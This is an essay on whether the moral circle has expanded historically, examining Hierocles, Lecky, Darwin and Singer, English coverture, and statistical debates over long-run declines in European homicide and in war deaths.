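# The historical expansion of the moral circle and whether it is a convergent trend

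## What does it mean to say that the moral circle has expanded?

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account for their own sake. A farmer who feeds a horse because hunger is bad for it, and not just because a starved horse ploughs badly, has included the horse in the circle. Many writers hold that the circle has grown over history from kin to tribe, then to nation, then to all of humanity, and that it is now starting to include animals.

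A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can itself act morally. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and be held responsible by others. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Moral weight is how much a being's interests count once it is inside the circle. The circle depends on whom people care about, so it can leave out some moral patients. A slave, for example, was a moral patient even where no free person recognised it. The claim that the circle has grown is therefore a historical one, and people can accept or reject it whether or not they think such growth is good.

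### From Hierocles to Singer

The image of a moral circle is much older than the claim that the circle has expanded. Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher whom Ramelli (2009), in *Hierocles the Stoic*, dates to the first half of the second century AD, described each person as standing inside a series of rings. The smallest ring surrounds the person's own mind and contains the body. The next rings hold parents, siblings, wife and children, then uncles, aunts, grandparents, nephews, nieces and cousins, and then more distant relatives. The rings beyond the family hold the local district, the tribe, the citizens of one's city, the people of neighbouring cities and those of the same ethnicity. The largest ring holds the entire human race, and no ring includes animals.

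Hierocles wanted his readers to pull the rings inward, treating the people in each one more like the people in the one before. He recommended calling cousins "brothers" and uncles "fathers", since he thought the names would strengthen the feeling. He conceded that goodwill drops as blood relation gets more distant, and asked only that people try to shorten the distance. He also did not want anyone to skip the inner rings, and in the same work he called it madness to court strangers while neglecting a brother. Hierocles was advising individuals, and did not claim that people had once cared about fewer rings or would later care about more.

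The historical claim appears in *History of European Morals* (Lecky, 1869), where the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky describes the circle widening from the family to a class, then a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and, last, "the dealings of man with the animal world". Lecky was defending the view that people perceive by intuition that benevolence is better than malevolence. His opponents pointed to infanticide, gladiators and slavery and asked how an intuition shared by everyone could have permitted them. He answered that different ages have no common standard but share a "unity of tendency", meaning that each age recognises the move towards benevolence as virtue but starts from a different place.

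Lecky's passage is limited as evidence for the order of the stages, because he needed the sequence to rescue a theory and did not assemble evidence for it. He also interpreted cases that seemed not to fit generously. He suggested that nomads killed their aged parents out of mercy, and that slavery began as a way to stop conquerors from killing their prisoners. Where he found no merciful motive, he concluded only that the standard of humanity had been very low. By this reasoning, hardly any cruelty could count against his view. Anyone testing the sequence has to decide beforehand what evidence would refute it.

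A few years later, Charles Darwin described a similar sequence in *The Descent of Man* and proposed a mechanism for it. He argued that early people practised the social virtues almost entirely within the tribe. Murder and robbery brought lasting disgrace only when committed against fellow members, and might even bring honour when committed against outsiders. As small tribes merged into larger communities, each person would see by "the simplest reason" that he should extend sympathy to members of his nation he had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep his sympathy from reaching people of all nations and races, though Darwin admitted that differences in appearance and habits made this barrier slow to fall. He thought sympathy for animals was among the last to develop. In his account, a few people honour and practise it first, and it then spreads to the young through teaching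 and example until it becomes part of public opinion.

Darwin's evidence for the early stages was thin. For his accounts of peoples he called savages, he relied heavily on reports by travellers and colonial officials, many of whose prejudices he shared. He also recorded facts that fit the scheme badly, such as the kindness that women in the African interior showed to the explorer Mungo Park, a stranger.

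The modern phrase comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, whose *The Expanding Circle* (1981) used Lecky's passage as its epigraph and restated the history in much the same order. Altruism had broadened from family and tribe to nation and race, and people were beginning to recognise obligations to all human beings. Singer credited much of this to reasoning, and added that the circle should keep expanding until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. The historical and moral claims are independent, since the case for including animals would be just as good if the circle had shrunk, and the circle could have grown for reasons unrelated to anyone's arguments. In a preface to the 2011 edition, Singer also left open how fast moral progress would continue, writing that the effect of worldwide digital communication on it "remains to be seen".

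### Four things that can change separately

Expansion of the moral circle can refer to at least four kinds of change, each of which can happen without the others, though the metaphor suggests a single boundary moving outward.

The moral circle's reach is who it includes, and its weight is how much each included being counts. Profession is what people say they owe others, in philosophy, scripture, speeches and opinion surveys. Behaviour is how they treat others, including through laws and markets.

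A moral circle can reach many more people while giving them very little weight. In one picture of the circle, everyone inside has equal weight and everyone outside has none. In another, closer to Hierocles, weight falls with distance and may never quite reach zero. Suppose that two societies each have a thousand members and a million foreigners beyond their borders. Both give members a weight of 1, but the first gives foreigners 0 and the second gives them 0.01. The second society's circle has about a thousand times the reach of the first. Yet it would still approve a policy under which a foreigner loses fifty units of welfare so that a member gains one, because fifty times 0.01 is only a half. It would object only if the foreigner lost more than a hundred units, so inclusion at that weight protects people from little except pointless cruelty and extremely lopsided trade-offs.

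"Expansion" can therefore mean that new beings enter the circle, or that those already inside receive more equal concern. Hierocles was recommending more equal concern. Singer wants equal weight given to the similar interests of all sentient beings, those capable of experiences that feel good or bad. This does not require identical treatment, since a pig has an interest in avoiding pain but none in voting. Lecky's view is somewhere between the two. His stages read like changes of membership, but he also wrote that the question of morals must always be one of proportion or degree.

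People can also profess concern for everyone without acting on it. Hierocles placed all of humanity in his largest ring while living in an empire full of slaves. He advised that a master would treat a slave well if he imagined their positions reversed, an exercise that gives some weight to the slave's interests but leaves him enslaved. A historian who dated universal concern by what philosophers professed could put it in the second century. One who dated it by the treatment of slavery would put it much later, since Darwin wrote in the 1870s that even the most civilised nations had only quite recently come to regard slavery as a crime. Neither date is wrong, because one concerns what people professed and the other how they behaved, and a good part of the disagreement about moral progress probably comes from people using evidence about one to answer questions about the other.

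### An example: married women around 1800

The position of English wives at the end of the eighteenth century shows why "Is this group in or out of the moral circle?" is often a poor question. The jurist William Blackstone wrote the best-known summary of that position, in the chapter excerpted as *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture, 1765*. Much of the law he described lasted well into the nineteenth century. Under its central doctrine, coverture, marriage made husband and wife one person in law and suspended the wife's separate legal existence for as long as it lasted.

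A wife in Blackstone's England was plainly inside the moral circle. Her husband had to provide her with necessities, as he did himself, and pay any debts she ran up for them. If he threatened her, she could obtain security of the peace, a court order that bound him to refrain from violence. But if someone injured her, she could sue only with her husband's agreement and in both their names. Most deeds she signed during the marriage were void, or a court could set them aside. The older law had let a husband beat his wife in "moderate correction", as he might a servant or a child. Blackstone reported that lawyers had begun to doubt this power a century earlier, but that the lower ranks still used it and the courts would still let a husband confine his wife for gross misbehaviour.

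Blackstone saw no slight to women in any of this. He wrote that most of a wife's legal disabilities were for her own protection, and that the female sex was a great favourite of English law. One could argue in his defence that the law gave her interests full weight and merely trusted someone else to judge them, but this is true of only a few of the rules, such as the one excusing a wife for certain crimes that her husband forced on her. Where their interests conflicted, hers gave way. The husband could lock up his wife, and Blackstone mentioned no matching power for her.

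In this case the reach of concern hardly changed afterwards, since wives were already inside the circle in 1765. But their interests came to count for more, and they gained the power to speak and sue for themselves. Parliament let them keep their own earnings only in 1870. A history that recorded only new admissions to the circle would miss all of these changes. Written law is also weaker evidence of how people lived than of what their society professed. Blackstone wrote a textbook, and courts adjusted its principles from case to case. His own outline includes an exception for the church courts, where a married woman could sue and be sued without her husband.

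### Why falling violence is only indirect evidence

The murder rate is some evidence of the size of the moral circle, and killings are better recorded than feelings. Other things being equal, people who care about strangers will kill fewer of them. But other things are rarely equal, and several of them reduce violence without any increase in sympathy.

Good policing can reduce violence without making people care more about one another. Darwin described a man with no sympathy, restrained only by fear of punishment and the belief that regard for others will serve his own interests in the long run. A country full of such men could have a very low murder rate if its police were good. Lecky noted that private vengeance was the only safeguard against crime before there was an effective system of justice. Once courts take over, a family that used to kill to deter its enemies can stop killing without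 caring about them any more than before. Wealth may have a similar effect, since a man with a steady wage and a house has more to lose in a knife fight. Two well-armed neighbours may also keep the peace for decades because each is afraid of the other.

The number of killings can be a misleading measure of moral concern. Coverture kept wives subordinate with very little killing, and a plantation where nobody dares to resist may record few homicides. People also sometimes go to war on behalf of outsiders, which raises the death toll but shows more concern for them than staying at home would.

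Levels of violence are better evidence of moral concern when the victims cannot hit back, nobody would punish the attacker, and the attacker would gain. If people hold back even then, policing, wealth and fear explain less of their restraint. These cases matter much more to the argument than murder statistics do, but they are rarer and harder to count.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The moral circle expands" can stand for any of three claims, and evidence for the weakest does not automatically support the others.

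The weakest claim is that moral concern has widened on balance. Supporting it requires comparing the same society at two dates across all affected groups, including any that lost standing in the meantime. A list of successful reforms is not enough, since it shows only that some groups gained. The comparison should also match laws with laws and conduct with conduct, or a new declaration could be mistaken for a change in behaviour. Finally, it needs a rule for weighing gains against losses. If one reform frees a million people while a new way of farming makes life worse for a billion birds, the overall result depends on how much a bird's welfare counts relative to a person's, which historical evidence cannot settle.

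A stronger claim is that concern widened independently in separate societies. The widening would then be a convergent trend, a change that different societies undergo because the same pressures or reasons push each of them the same way. The rival explanation is diffusion, in which a norm starts in one place and spreads by contact, conquest, treaty or imitation. Darwin's account of how sympathy for animals spreads, from a few pioneers by teaching and example, describes diffusion inside one society, and norms can cross borders the same way. If twenty countries ban a practice after signing the same treaty, one may have arrived at the norm itself and the other nineteen copied it. Evidence for convergence would have to come from societies that began to change before they had much contact with one another, or that changed in ways their neighbours and conquerors had not. Lecky's sequence cannot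 provide this evidence because it covers Europe, whose peoples had been in close contact for centuries through shared books and wars.

The strongest claim is that any social intelligence would widen its concern, whatever its ancestry. Readers sometimes attribute this claim to Darwin. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts, including parental affection, would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level, but he denied that it would be a conscience like ours. If people grew up under the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls.

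Sidgwick assumed that intelligence makes any instinct milder, whereas Darwin thought it could just as well help an animal act on the instinct, and the whole claim depends on which of them is right. Reason might even extend a bee's duty to kill her brothers from one hive to all hives, which would widen the scope of her conscience without making it any kinder.

Human history could more easily weaken this strongest claim than support it. If separate human societies failed to converge, we would have little reason to expect convergence from minds less like ours. If they did converge, the cause might be something all humans share, such as a long childhood or an inherited capacity for sympathy. A defender therefore has to say which features of a mind cause its concern to widen, and show that they would do so without the rest of the human inheritance. The defender also has to say how long this should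 take, because no evidence could refute a prediction that concern will widen "eventually".

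## Did killing decline in Europe, and did self-control cause it?

The homicide rate is the number of killings per 100,000 inhabitants per year, excluding war deaths and executions. In western Europe it is now close to 1. For the years before 1500, historians have published local estimates ranging from about 6 to 150. The psychologist Steven Pinker discusses this decline at length in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his history of declining violence. Before using the decline as evidence about the moral circle, we need to know whether killing really fell that far, and whether it fell because people cared more about one another.

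### Building a rate from a court roll

Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, uses the records of a London court to show how historians estimate medieval homicide rates. In 1278 royal justices held an eyre, a court that had to inquire into every homicide since its last visit, twenty-five years earlier. Its clerks recorded 145 killings, mostly from quarrels that had turned into fights, often after drinking. That is 5.8 killings a year, or 14.5 per 100,000 people if London had about 40,000 inhabitants. The clerks' count may be nearly complete, but the population is a modern estimate, and with 60,000 inhabitants the rate would be below 10.

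Few places have records as good as the eyre rolls. Some registers list bodies, because a coroner (the official who investigated sudden deaths) or a town surgeon examined each corpse even if the killer was unknown. Most of the surviving evidence lists defendants instead, and in early modern Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten brought a suspect to court. German towns also kept books of people they had banished, many of whom had fled before any trial. Switching from one type of record to another can make killing appear to decline when it didn't. Homicide rates in German towns seem to drop sharply soon after 1400, around the time banishment without trial went out of use, after which historians have to rely on court records.

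### What Eisner's series shows

By 2003 Eisner had collected about 390 local estimates from more than ninety publications, and by 2014 he had 823. In the 2003 data, the European average is 32 for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries together and 41 for the fifteenth. It then falls to 19 in the sixteenth century, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth, 2.6 in the nineteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The table below gives his averages by region, with an asterisk where he had fewer than five estimates.

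| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 17th century, first half | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 17th century, second half | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3* | – |
| 18th century, second half | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 8* | 9 |
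| 1875–99 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–74 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Homicide rates seem to have fallen first in England and the Low Countries. In Swedish towns they were still 30 to 60 around 1600, then fell quickly from about 1620. Italy's rate fell steeply only after the mid-nineteenth century, and in the early 1880s it was 45 in the district of Palermo and less than 4 in the district of Milan.

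In the violent centuries the upper classes fought as much as anyone. Between 1324 and 1406, nobles made up about 4 per cent of Venice's population, 18 per cent of its recorded violent offenders and 4 per cent of its murderers. In Sardinia, which was still violent in the late eighteenth century, the 6,000 nobles committed 51 recorded homicides between 1767 and 1789. Their rate of 37 per 100,000 a year was about the same as for the rest of the island. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the wealthy had given up violence after about 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. Eisner infers from scattered studies like these that elites withdrew from violence more than other people did. He has since pursued the idea that they also withdrew earlier, coding the deaths of 1,513 European rulers between 600 and 1800 for work he presents in *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los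 homicidios*.

Most of the decline came from men killing fewer men in taverns and streets, so women became a larger share of victims. They were about 7 per cent of homicide victims when the rate was around 30 per 100,000 inhabitants, and 27 per cent when it was around 3. The rate for male victims therefore fell from about 28 to 2.2, while the rate for female victims fell only from about 2.1 to 0.8. These figures are rough because they rest on some thirty estimates from different places, but killings within the family show a similar pattern. They were about 5 per cent of English homicides in the thirteenth century, when the rate was 22, and 55 per cent in the 1850s and 1860s, when it was about 1. The rate of family killing therefore roughly halved, while the rate of all other killing fell from about 21 to less than 0.5. The killers changed little, since fewer than 15 per cent were women in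 almost every century and place with records, and violent offenders were mostly young.

### The rise after 1960

The decline was interrupted after the 1950s. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner (2008) assembled national statistics for seventeen countries, nine of which have nearly complete series from the late nineteenth century. The average homicide rate in those nine fell from 2.5 in the 1870s to 0.8 in the 1950s, then rose to 1.4 in the 1990s and slipped to 1.3 in 2000–2004. Young men account for a large part of the earlier fall. The rate at which Swiss men in their twenties were killed dropped from 7.1 around 1880 to 0.4 around 1960.

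Homicide rates in most western countries began falling again in the early or middle 1990s. England and Wales followed later, and *The homicide drop in England and Wales 2004–2014* (2022) puts the peak there in 2004. The UK's Office for National Statistics counted 522 victims in the year to March 2025, or 0.86 per 100,000, the lowest rate since 1977 (*Homicide in England and Wales*, 2026). The count for the year to September 2025 was 499 (Roch Valley Radio, *Homicides in England and Wales at lowest level since 1980s*). Scotland had 45 victims in 2024–25, its fewest for almost fifty years, and Eisner told the BBC that rates had fallen similarly across Europe (BBC News, *Homicides at lowest level in nearly 50 years, ONS says*).

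### How much of the fall is real?

In *Hard numbers?*, Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021) obtained Eisner's database from him, re-examined the underlying studies and concluded that nobody has yet proved a decline since the late Middle Ages. Their case is strongest for the period before about 1600. In England, virtually no records usable for a homicide rate survive from about 1350 to 1559. The English rate in Eisner's table falls from 23 to 7 across that gap, so nobody can say when the fall happened. The records before and after the gap also come from different courts.

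Nuremberg is a more worrying case, because its homicide rate depends on which years a historian counts. Martin Schüßler, working from the city's books of banished people, left out every year with no recorded killing, reasoning that the records for those years must be incomplete. He got rates between 20 and 65. But many of the omitted years have entries for other crimes, so the clerks were evidently still keeping records. When Schwerhoff and colleagues excluded only the years with no entries at all, the average over eighty years was 7.5. Eisner's database has 20 for the city, and a table in his 2003 article has 14.

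Oxford's much-quoted homicide rate of 110 per 100,000 depends on a similar choice. The historian who calculated it had six years of coroners' rolls, dropped the two years with the fewest killings and divided by a population of about 6,000. In a town that size, a rate of 110 means six or seven deaths a year.

Population figures can be just as inaccurate. Eisner's database uses an older estimate of at most 12,000 people for Hertfordshire in the late sixteenth century, but a newer estimate is around 58,000. The revision cuts the county's homicide rate from 4.4 to 1.4, England's rate in the 1990s. Revising the Sussex population in the same way cuts its rate from 10.1 to 3.0.

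Cologne shows the effect of a more ordinary error in a population estimate. Officials there registered 56 violent deaths in the thirteen years from 1468 to 1481, or 4.3 a year. Schwerhoff and colleagues use a population of 40,000, which gives a rate of about 10.8 per 100,000. A population of 30,000 would give 14.4, and one of 50,000 would give 8.6. That range is wide enough to create or hide a trend between one half-century and the next, but all of it is far above the German rate of about 1 in the 1990s.

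The critics also think that lethal violence in Cologne stayed at roughly the same level until around 1700. They give an annual rate of 8 per 100,000 people for 1699 to 1718. But they say they assumed a population of 50,000, and 64 deaths in twenty years would then make the rate 6.4, so there may have been a modest decline.

The sociologist Wolfgang Knöbl has defended Eisner's figures by arguing that mistakes in hundreds of local estimates ought to cancel out. He adds that the most likely mistake is that medieval officials missed killings modern police would find, which would make the true fall even steeper. Schwerhoff and colleagues answer that researchers' choices bias the estimates in one direction, because historians tend to dismiss low early counts as incomplete and accept high ones, as happened at Nuremberg and Oxford. Pieter Spierenburg, the Dutch historian whose Amsterdam series is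 part of the main evidence for the decline, openly made it a rule that low rates from early court records prove nothing, while very high ones definitely indicate a trend. Eisner's database also lacks some peaceful districts, including three provinces of northern Sweden where the rate never passed 4 in the sixteenth century.

This is a good answer to the claim that no bias is known, but a much weaker explanation for the size of the fall. Eisner's database has a figure of 20 for Nuremberg, somewhat less than three times the recalculated 7.5, whereas his European averages fall by a factor of about thirty between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. Schwerhoff and colleagues themselves accept that violence seems to have declined in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in parts of England, in Frankfurt, in Stockholm and, less clearly, in Amsterdam. In Kent, which has an unbroken series from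 1560 to 1985, the rate dropped about tenfold.

So killing fell a great deal after 1600. It probably fell before then too, but nobody can say by how much, and an average such as 41 for the fifteenth century deserves very little trust. Readers of popular charts can easily miss this uncertainty. The chart in Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* begins in 1250 and plots an estimate for a whole century at the century's middle year, although its notes warn that the records are fragmentary.

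### Medicine, weapons and age

Modern doctors would have saved many medieval victims, so part of the fall in killings could reflect better treatment of wounds. The historian Eric Monkkonen proposed using the time victims took to die to estimate how many could have been saved. Victims who die within an hour or two mostly can't be saved even now, but modern surgeons could save the great majority of those who lived longer than a day. About 30 per cent of victims lived that long in seventeenth-century Castile, and about half did in mid-nineteenth-century New York. Even on the generous assumption that a modern hospital would save two thirds of all victims, Cologne's rate of 10.8 would fall to 3.6, still more than three times the recent German rate.

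Most historians doubt that medicine made much difference to a wounded person's chances before the late nineteenth century, so it cannot explain the fall in killing between 1600 and 1850. It matters more for recent decades. Eisner cites an estimate that American homicide rates in the late 1990s would have been up to three times higher with the medicine of 1960. If anything similar is true of Europe, serious violence rose more after 1960 than homicide rates did, and today's low rates are partly due to better medical care.

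Weapons also affect the rate of killing. Most killers in Kent used blades in the sixteenth century, but by the middle of the nineteenth most beat their victims to death. When men stop carrying knives, fewer brawls end in death, even if brawls are just as common.

Age structure probably matters less. Young men do most of the killing in nearly every society, so a population with more of them will have a higher rate even if nobody behaves differently. But even if young men committed every killing, increasing their share of the population by half would raise the rate only by half. Eisner adjusted the modern series for age in England and Wales and in Switzerland, the two countries where he had the data, and the adjustment made little difference. Nobody can make the same adjustment for the Middle Ages, when plague and migration could change a town's population within a few years.

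### Elias and the civilizing process

The sociologist Norbert Elias published *The Civilizing Process* in 1939, decades before anyone had charted homicide rates over the long run. He wanted to explain why Europeans had become more restrained in everything from table manners to fighting. His account begins with the warrior nobles of the Middle Ages, who pursued their interests by force. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, kings took control of the means of violence over large territories. Nobles lost their military role and moved to court, where polished manners and self-control brought more reward than fighting did. Over the same centuries, trade lengthened what Elias called the chains of interdependence. A merchant who relies on suppliers, carriers and lenders in several towns has strong reasons to think ahead and to avoid violence against them.

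Courtly manners then spread from the nobility to other classes. Finally, self-control became a habit, rather than a product of fear or calculation. The average person became less impulsive, and killing declined.

The theory has strengths. Elias expected a fall in violence before historians had measured one, and on the scattered evidence available, violence in northern Europe seems to have fallen first among elites. Medieval killings were mostly unplanned, and people with poor self-control commit more violence today. But historians cannot measure self-control in past populations directly, so they use indirect measures. Eisner compared book production with homicide in thirteen European regions between 1450 and 1800, on the idea that reading trains self-control, and found that differences in the number of books accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in killing. This is weak support, because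 books multiplied almost everywhere over those centuries while killing fell, and anything else that grew steadily would also look like a cause.

Other evidence counts against the idea that strong states reduced killing. The Low Countries became peaceful early without a strong central government, and England had few soldiers and little bureaucracy. Medieval and early modern Italian cities stayed violent even though they had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants. There is also evidence against markets as a cause, since homicide rose between the 1820s and the 1840s in the industrial districts of northern England and Scotland, where markets were growing fastest.

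The rise in killing after 1960 is also hard to explain with Elias's theory, because it came in a period of peace, expanding states and growing trade. Some of Elias's followers call it a "decivilizing process", but Eisner points out that this mostly renames the rise. He suspects that ideals of how to live changed, and that schools, churches and families first taught restraint and then valued it less. That could explain both the Victorian fall and the later rise, though he too proposed his explanation after seeing the trend in homicide rates.

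The last step, from outer control to inner habit, is the hardest to test. If restraint had become a habit, it should have survived a gap in policing. Recorded homicides rose sharply in most occupied countries near the end of the Second World War. Many of these were probably killings by partisans, but Eisner thinks ordinary violence may also have risen while there was no regular police force.

### Courts, honour and the churches

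Killing could also have become less attractive without any change in people's characters. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed to death another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen compensated the dead man's family and remained a respectable citizen. A man in his position risked little by killing and might have lost his good name by walking away. Between about 1480 and 1530, the city fought over the doctrine of honourable manslaughter and abandoned it. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges across the continent began to punish homicide as a crime instead of leaving families to settle it by payment or revenge.

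State jurisdiction over killing explains the end of the feud better than self-control does, because people can plan and carry out a feud patiently. It explains less in other cases. For example, the English crown had claimed sole jurisdiction over homicide since the Normans, but England was still violent in the thirteenth century.

The declining importance of honour is harder to separate from the decline in fighting it is supposed to explain. From about the middle of the seventeenth century, northern Europeans took insults less seriously, which gave men one less reason to fight. But if historians infer that honour mattered less mainly from the fact that men fought less, they haven't explained why fighting declined.

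Protestantism is a possible cause that can at least be identified independently of the decline in killing. Ministers preached sobriety, duty and constant examination of one's conscience. In Swedish towns, the fall in killing after about 1630 coincided with a Lutheran campaign about sin and human dignity, without any matching growth in state intervention. But the timing fits Europe as a whole badly. Brussels, which remained Catholic, went from about 20 killings per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century to 4 or 5 in the seventeenth, and Italy became peaceful later without turning Protestant. If religious discipline helped reduce killing, Catholic discipline must have helped too.

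Trust in government is another possible explanation. Roth (2024) argues in *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* that Americans kill more often when they doubt their government's legitimacy, feel alienated from their fellow citizens or resent their place in society. Trust also differed between northern and southern Europe. Historians of Rome describe a deep rift between people and authorities there, whereas northern governments slowly gained acceptance. Eisner himself thinks the long decline is more consistent with trust than with coercion.

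Self-control probably played some part, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause. Most of these explanations were devised after the data were known, and almost all the proposed causes were changing at the same time. To separate their effects, historians would have to compare regions such as those with strong courts but few readers, or active churches but weak states, and little such work exists.

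### What the decline says about moral concern

The decline was mostly in killings between men of similar standing, who were often armed and had friends to avenge them, so fear could explain much of the restraint. Killings of women and family members, who were usually weaker than their killers, fell much less. The figures are least complete for the most helpless victims. Nineteenth-century statistics missed many killings of newborns, which were easy to conceal and which midwives sometimes condoned.

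Killing can even decline because people unite against outsiders. Eisner describes Roth's earlier research on colonial New England, where the homicide rate among European colonists was above 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637, fell to between 7 and 9 over the next four decades and reached about 1 by the end of the eighteenth century. Roth found that the sudden drop coincided with intense Protestant and racial solidarity, as the colonists united against the native inhabitants and the French, and not with better courts or greater prosperity. Anyone who used the homicide rate to measure the moral circle would therefore conclude that it was expanding when the colonists were excluding outsiders more firmly.

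The sociologist Émile Durkheim offered another explanation. He thought killing declined as individuals broke free of their sacred duties to family and group, most clearly the duty to avenge relatives. On this account, people became less dangerous to strangers only because they felt less bound to their own families.

The best evidence of wider concern in this record is probably that elites became less violent. Venetian nobles attacked people below them more often than those people attacked nobles, so a noble who gave up violence was often sparing someone weaker. Lutheran preachers in Sweden urged sympathy for the weak, which suggests that some people saw restraint in those terms. But nobles gave up violence during the same centuries that kings and judges made it riskier for them, and we can't tell from homicide rates whether they acted out of pity or fear of the courts.

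## Has war become less deadly?

Pinker's case for declining violence covers war as well as murder. He argues that people who lived without a state, as hunter-gatherers or small farmers, were far more likely to die in fighting than citizens of modern states are. He also argues that war has been unusually limited since 1945, above all between great powers. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period after 1945 the "long peace" because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war with each other, although other wars continued.

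War should be better evidence about the moral circle than tavern fights are, because its victims are mostly foreigners or members of a rival group. But trends in war are much harder to measure, because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. Several quiet decades may therefore be just luck.

### Fighting before states

Violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths on average at the twenty-one prehistoric sites Pinker lists. His worldwide figure for the twentieth century is about 3 per cent, even with genocides and man-made famines included. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in *Pinker's List* (2013) that the sites are a poor sample of prehistory because most had unusually high casualties. Archaeologists are more likely to write about a mass grave than a cemetery with few violent deaths, so averages of published cases tend to be too high. But violent deaths can also be undercounted,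 because some fatal wounds, such as an arrow through the stomach, may leave no mark on the skeleton.

The size of a society also affects the percentage. A village of a hundred people that loses five men in a raid has lost 5 per cent of its population, and a country of fifty million would have to lose 2.5 million people to match that. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset, citing work by Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, sees little evidence that war deaths grow in proportion to population (*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, 2019). If deaths grow more slowly than population, large societies will have lower percentages even when their members are just as willing to fight. The high figures are probably right for some societies without states, but we can't infer from them how violent people were in general before states existed.

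### How one war can dominate the total

In 1858 the English historian H. T. Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining, citing nearly forty years of peace before the latest hostilities. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, quote him as a warning, because the following century was the most murderous in history. They think Pinker has made the same mistake. War deaths have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total, so averages over short periods are misleading.

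Suppose, for example, that a war starts every two years, and that out of every hundred wars, ninety kill 10,000 people each, nine kill a million each and one kills fifty million. The hundred wars kill 59.9 million people in total, more than four fifths of them in the largest war. The average is about 600,000 deaths per war, but a historian who had seen only the other ninety-nine would calculate an average of 100,000.

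Suppose that each new war always has a 1 per cent chance of being a giant one. The chance of getting through seventy years, or thirty-five wars, without a giant war is then 0.99 to the power of 35, or about 70 per cent. If people had become more peaceful and halved the risk, the chance would be 84 per cent. Seventy quiet years are therefore only slightly more likely if the risk has halved than if it has stayed the same. With an unchanged risk, the quiet would have to last almost 600 years before its probability fell below 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

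The real record is similarly lopsided. Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts since the first century AD that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. The median conflict killed 40,000 people, but the average was 1.07 million.

### Testing the long peace

Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least ten million deaths came 136 years apart on average, though their 2015 paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, gives 133 years. No war since 1945 has killed that many people. But if such wars occur at random with an average gap of 136 years, the chance of an eighty-year stretch without one is about 55 per cent. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that "we cannot say" whether the world has become more peaceful. Their 2015 paper goes further and calls humanity over the last 500 years "as violent as usual". The same evidence can't establish that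 either, because a lull this short would be likely whether or not the risk had fallen.

Clauset ran a more detailed test on the Correlates of War, a standard database that lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 and counts only battle deaths. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people, as a quarter of them did. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the date of every war but drawing its death toll at random from the 95 real ones. A period at least as long and as calm as the one after 1940 appeared in 62 per cent of these simulations. He estimated that the calm would have to last about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

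Clauset's counts also suggest that the first half of the twentieth century was the unusual period. Ten of the nineteen earlier wars began between 1914 and 1939. The other nine began in the ninety-one years before 1914, or about one every ten years, compared with one every 12.8 years after 1940.

Other statisticians found a change in the same 95 wars. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) looked for the year that best divides the record into two periods with different distributions of battle deaths, and found that 1950 was the most likely. They are unsure of the date. In an earlier analysis, the group picked 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that 1945 and the end of the Vietnam War were also possible.

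Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of changes and used two larger databases that include civil wars. They found likely changes around 1910 and 1950, and possible ones in the 1830s and 1990s. Both world wars fall between the two likely dates, so the results support a decline after 1950, but mainly relative to the exceptionally violent forty years before it.

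### Why the same wars give different answers

These results conflict less than they seem to. Clauset asked whether an unchanged process could have produced the record of wars, and found that it easily could. Nygård and colleagues asked when a change, if there was one, would best fit the data. A modest improvement around 1950 would be consistent with both findings, and Clauset accepts that there may have been a change, though not a dramatic one.

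The researchers also gave different weight to small wars. Clauset's curve describes only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, because smaller ones do not fit it well. Nygård and colleagues modelled all 95. A test that concentrates on so few large wars will miss many real changes.

The database itself may be a bigger problem. For the years before the First World War, the Correlates of War list of wars between states includes only countries that Britain or France recognised. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that it therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884. It also begins just after the Napoleonic Wars. These gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later decline.

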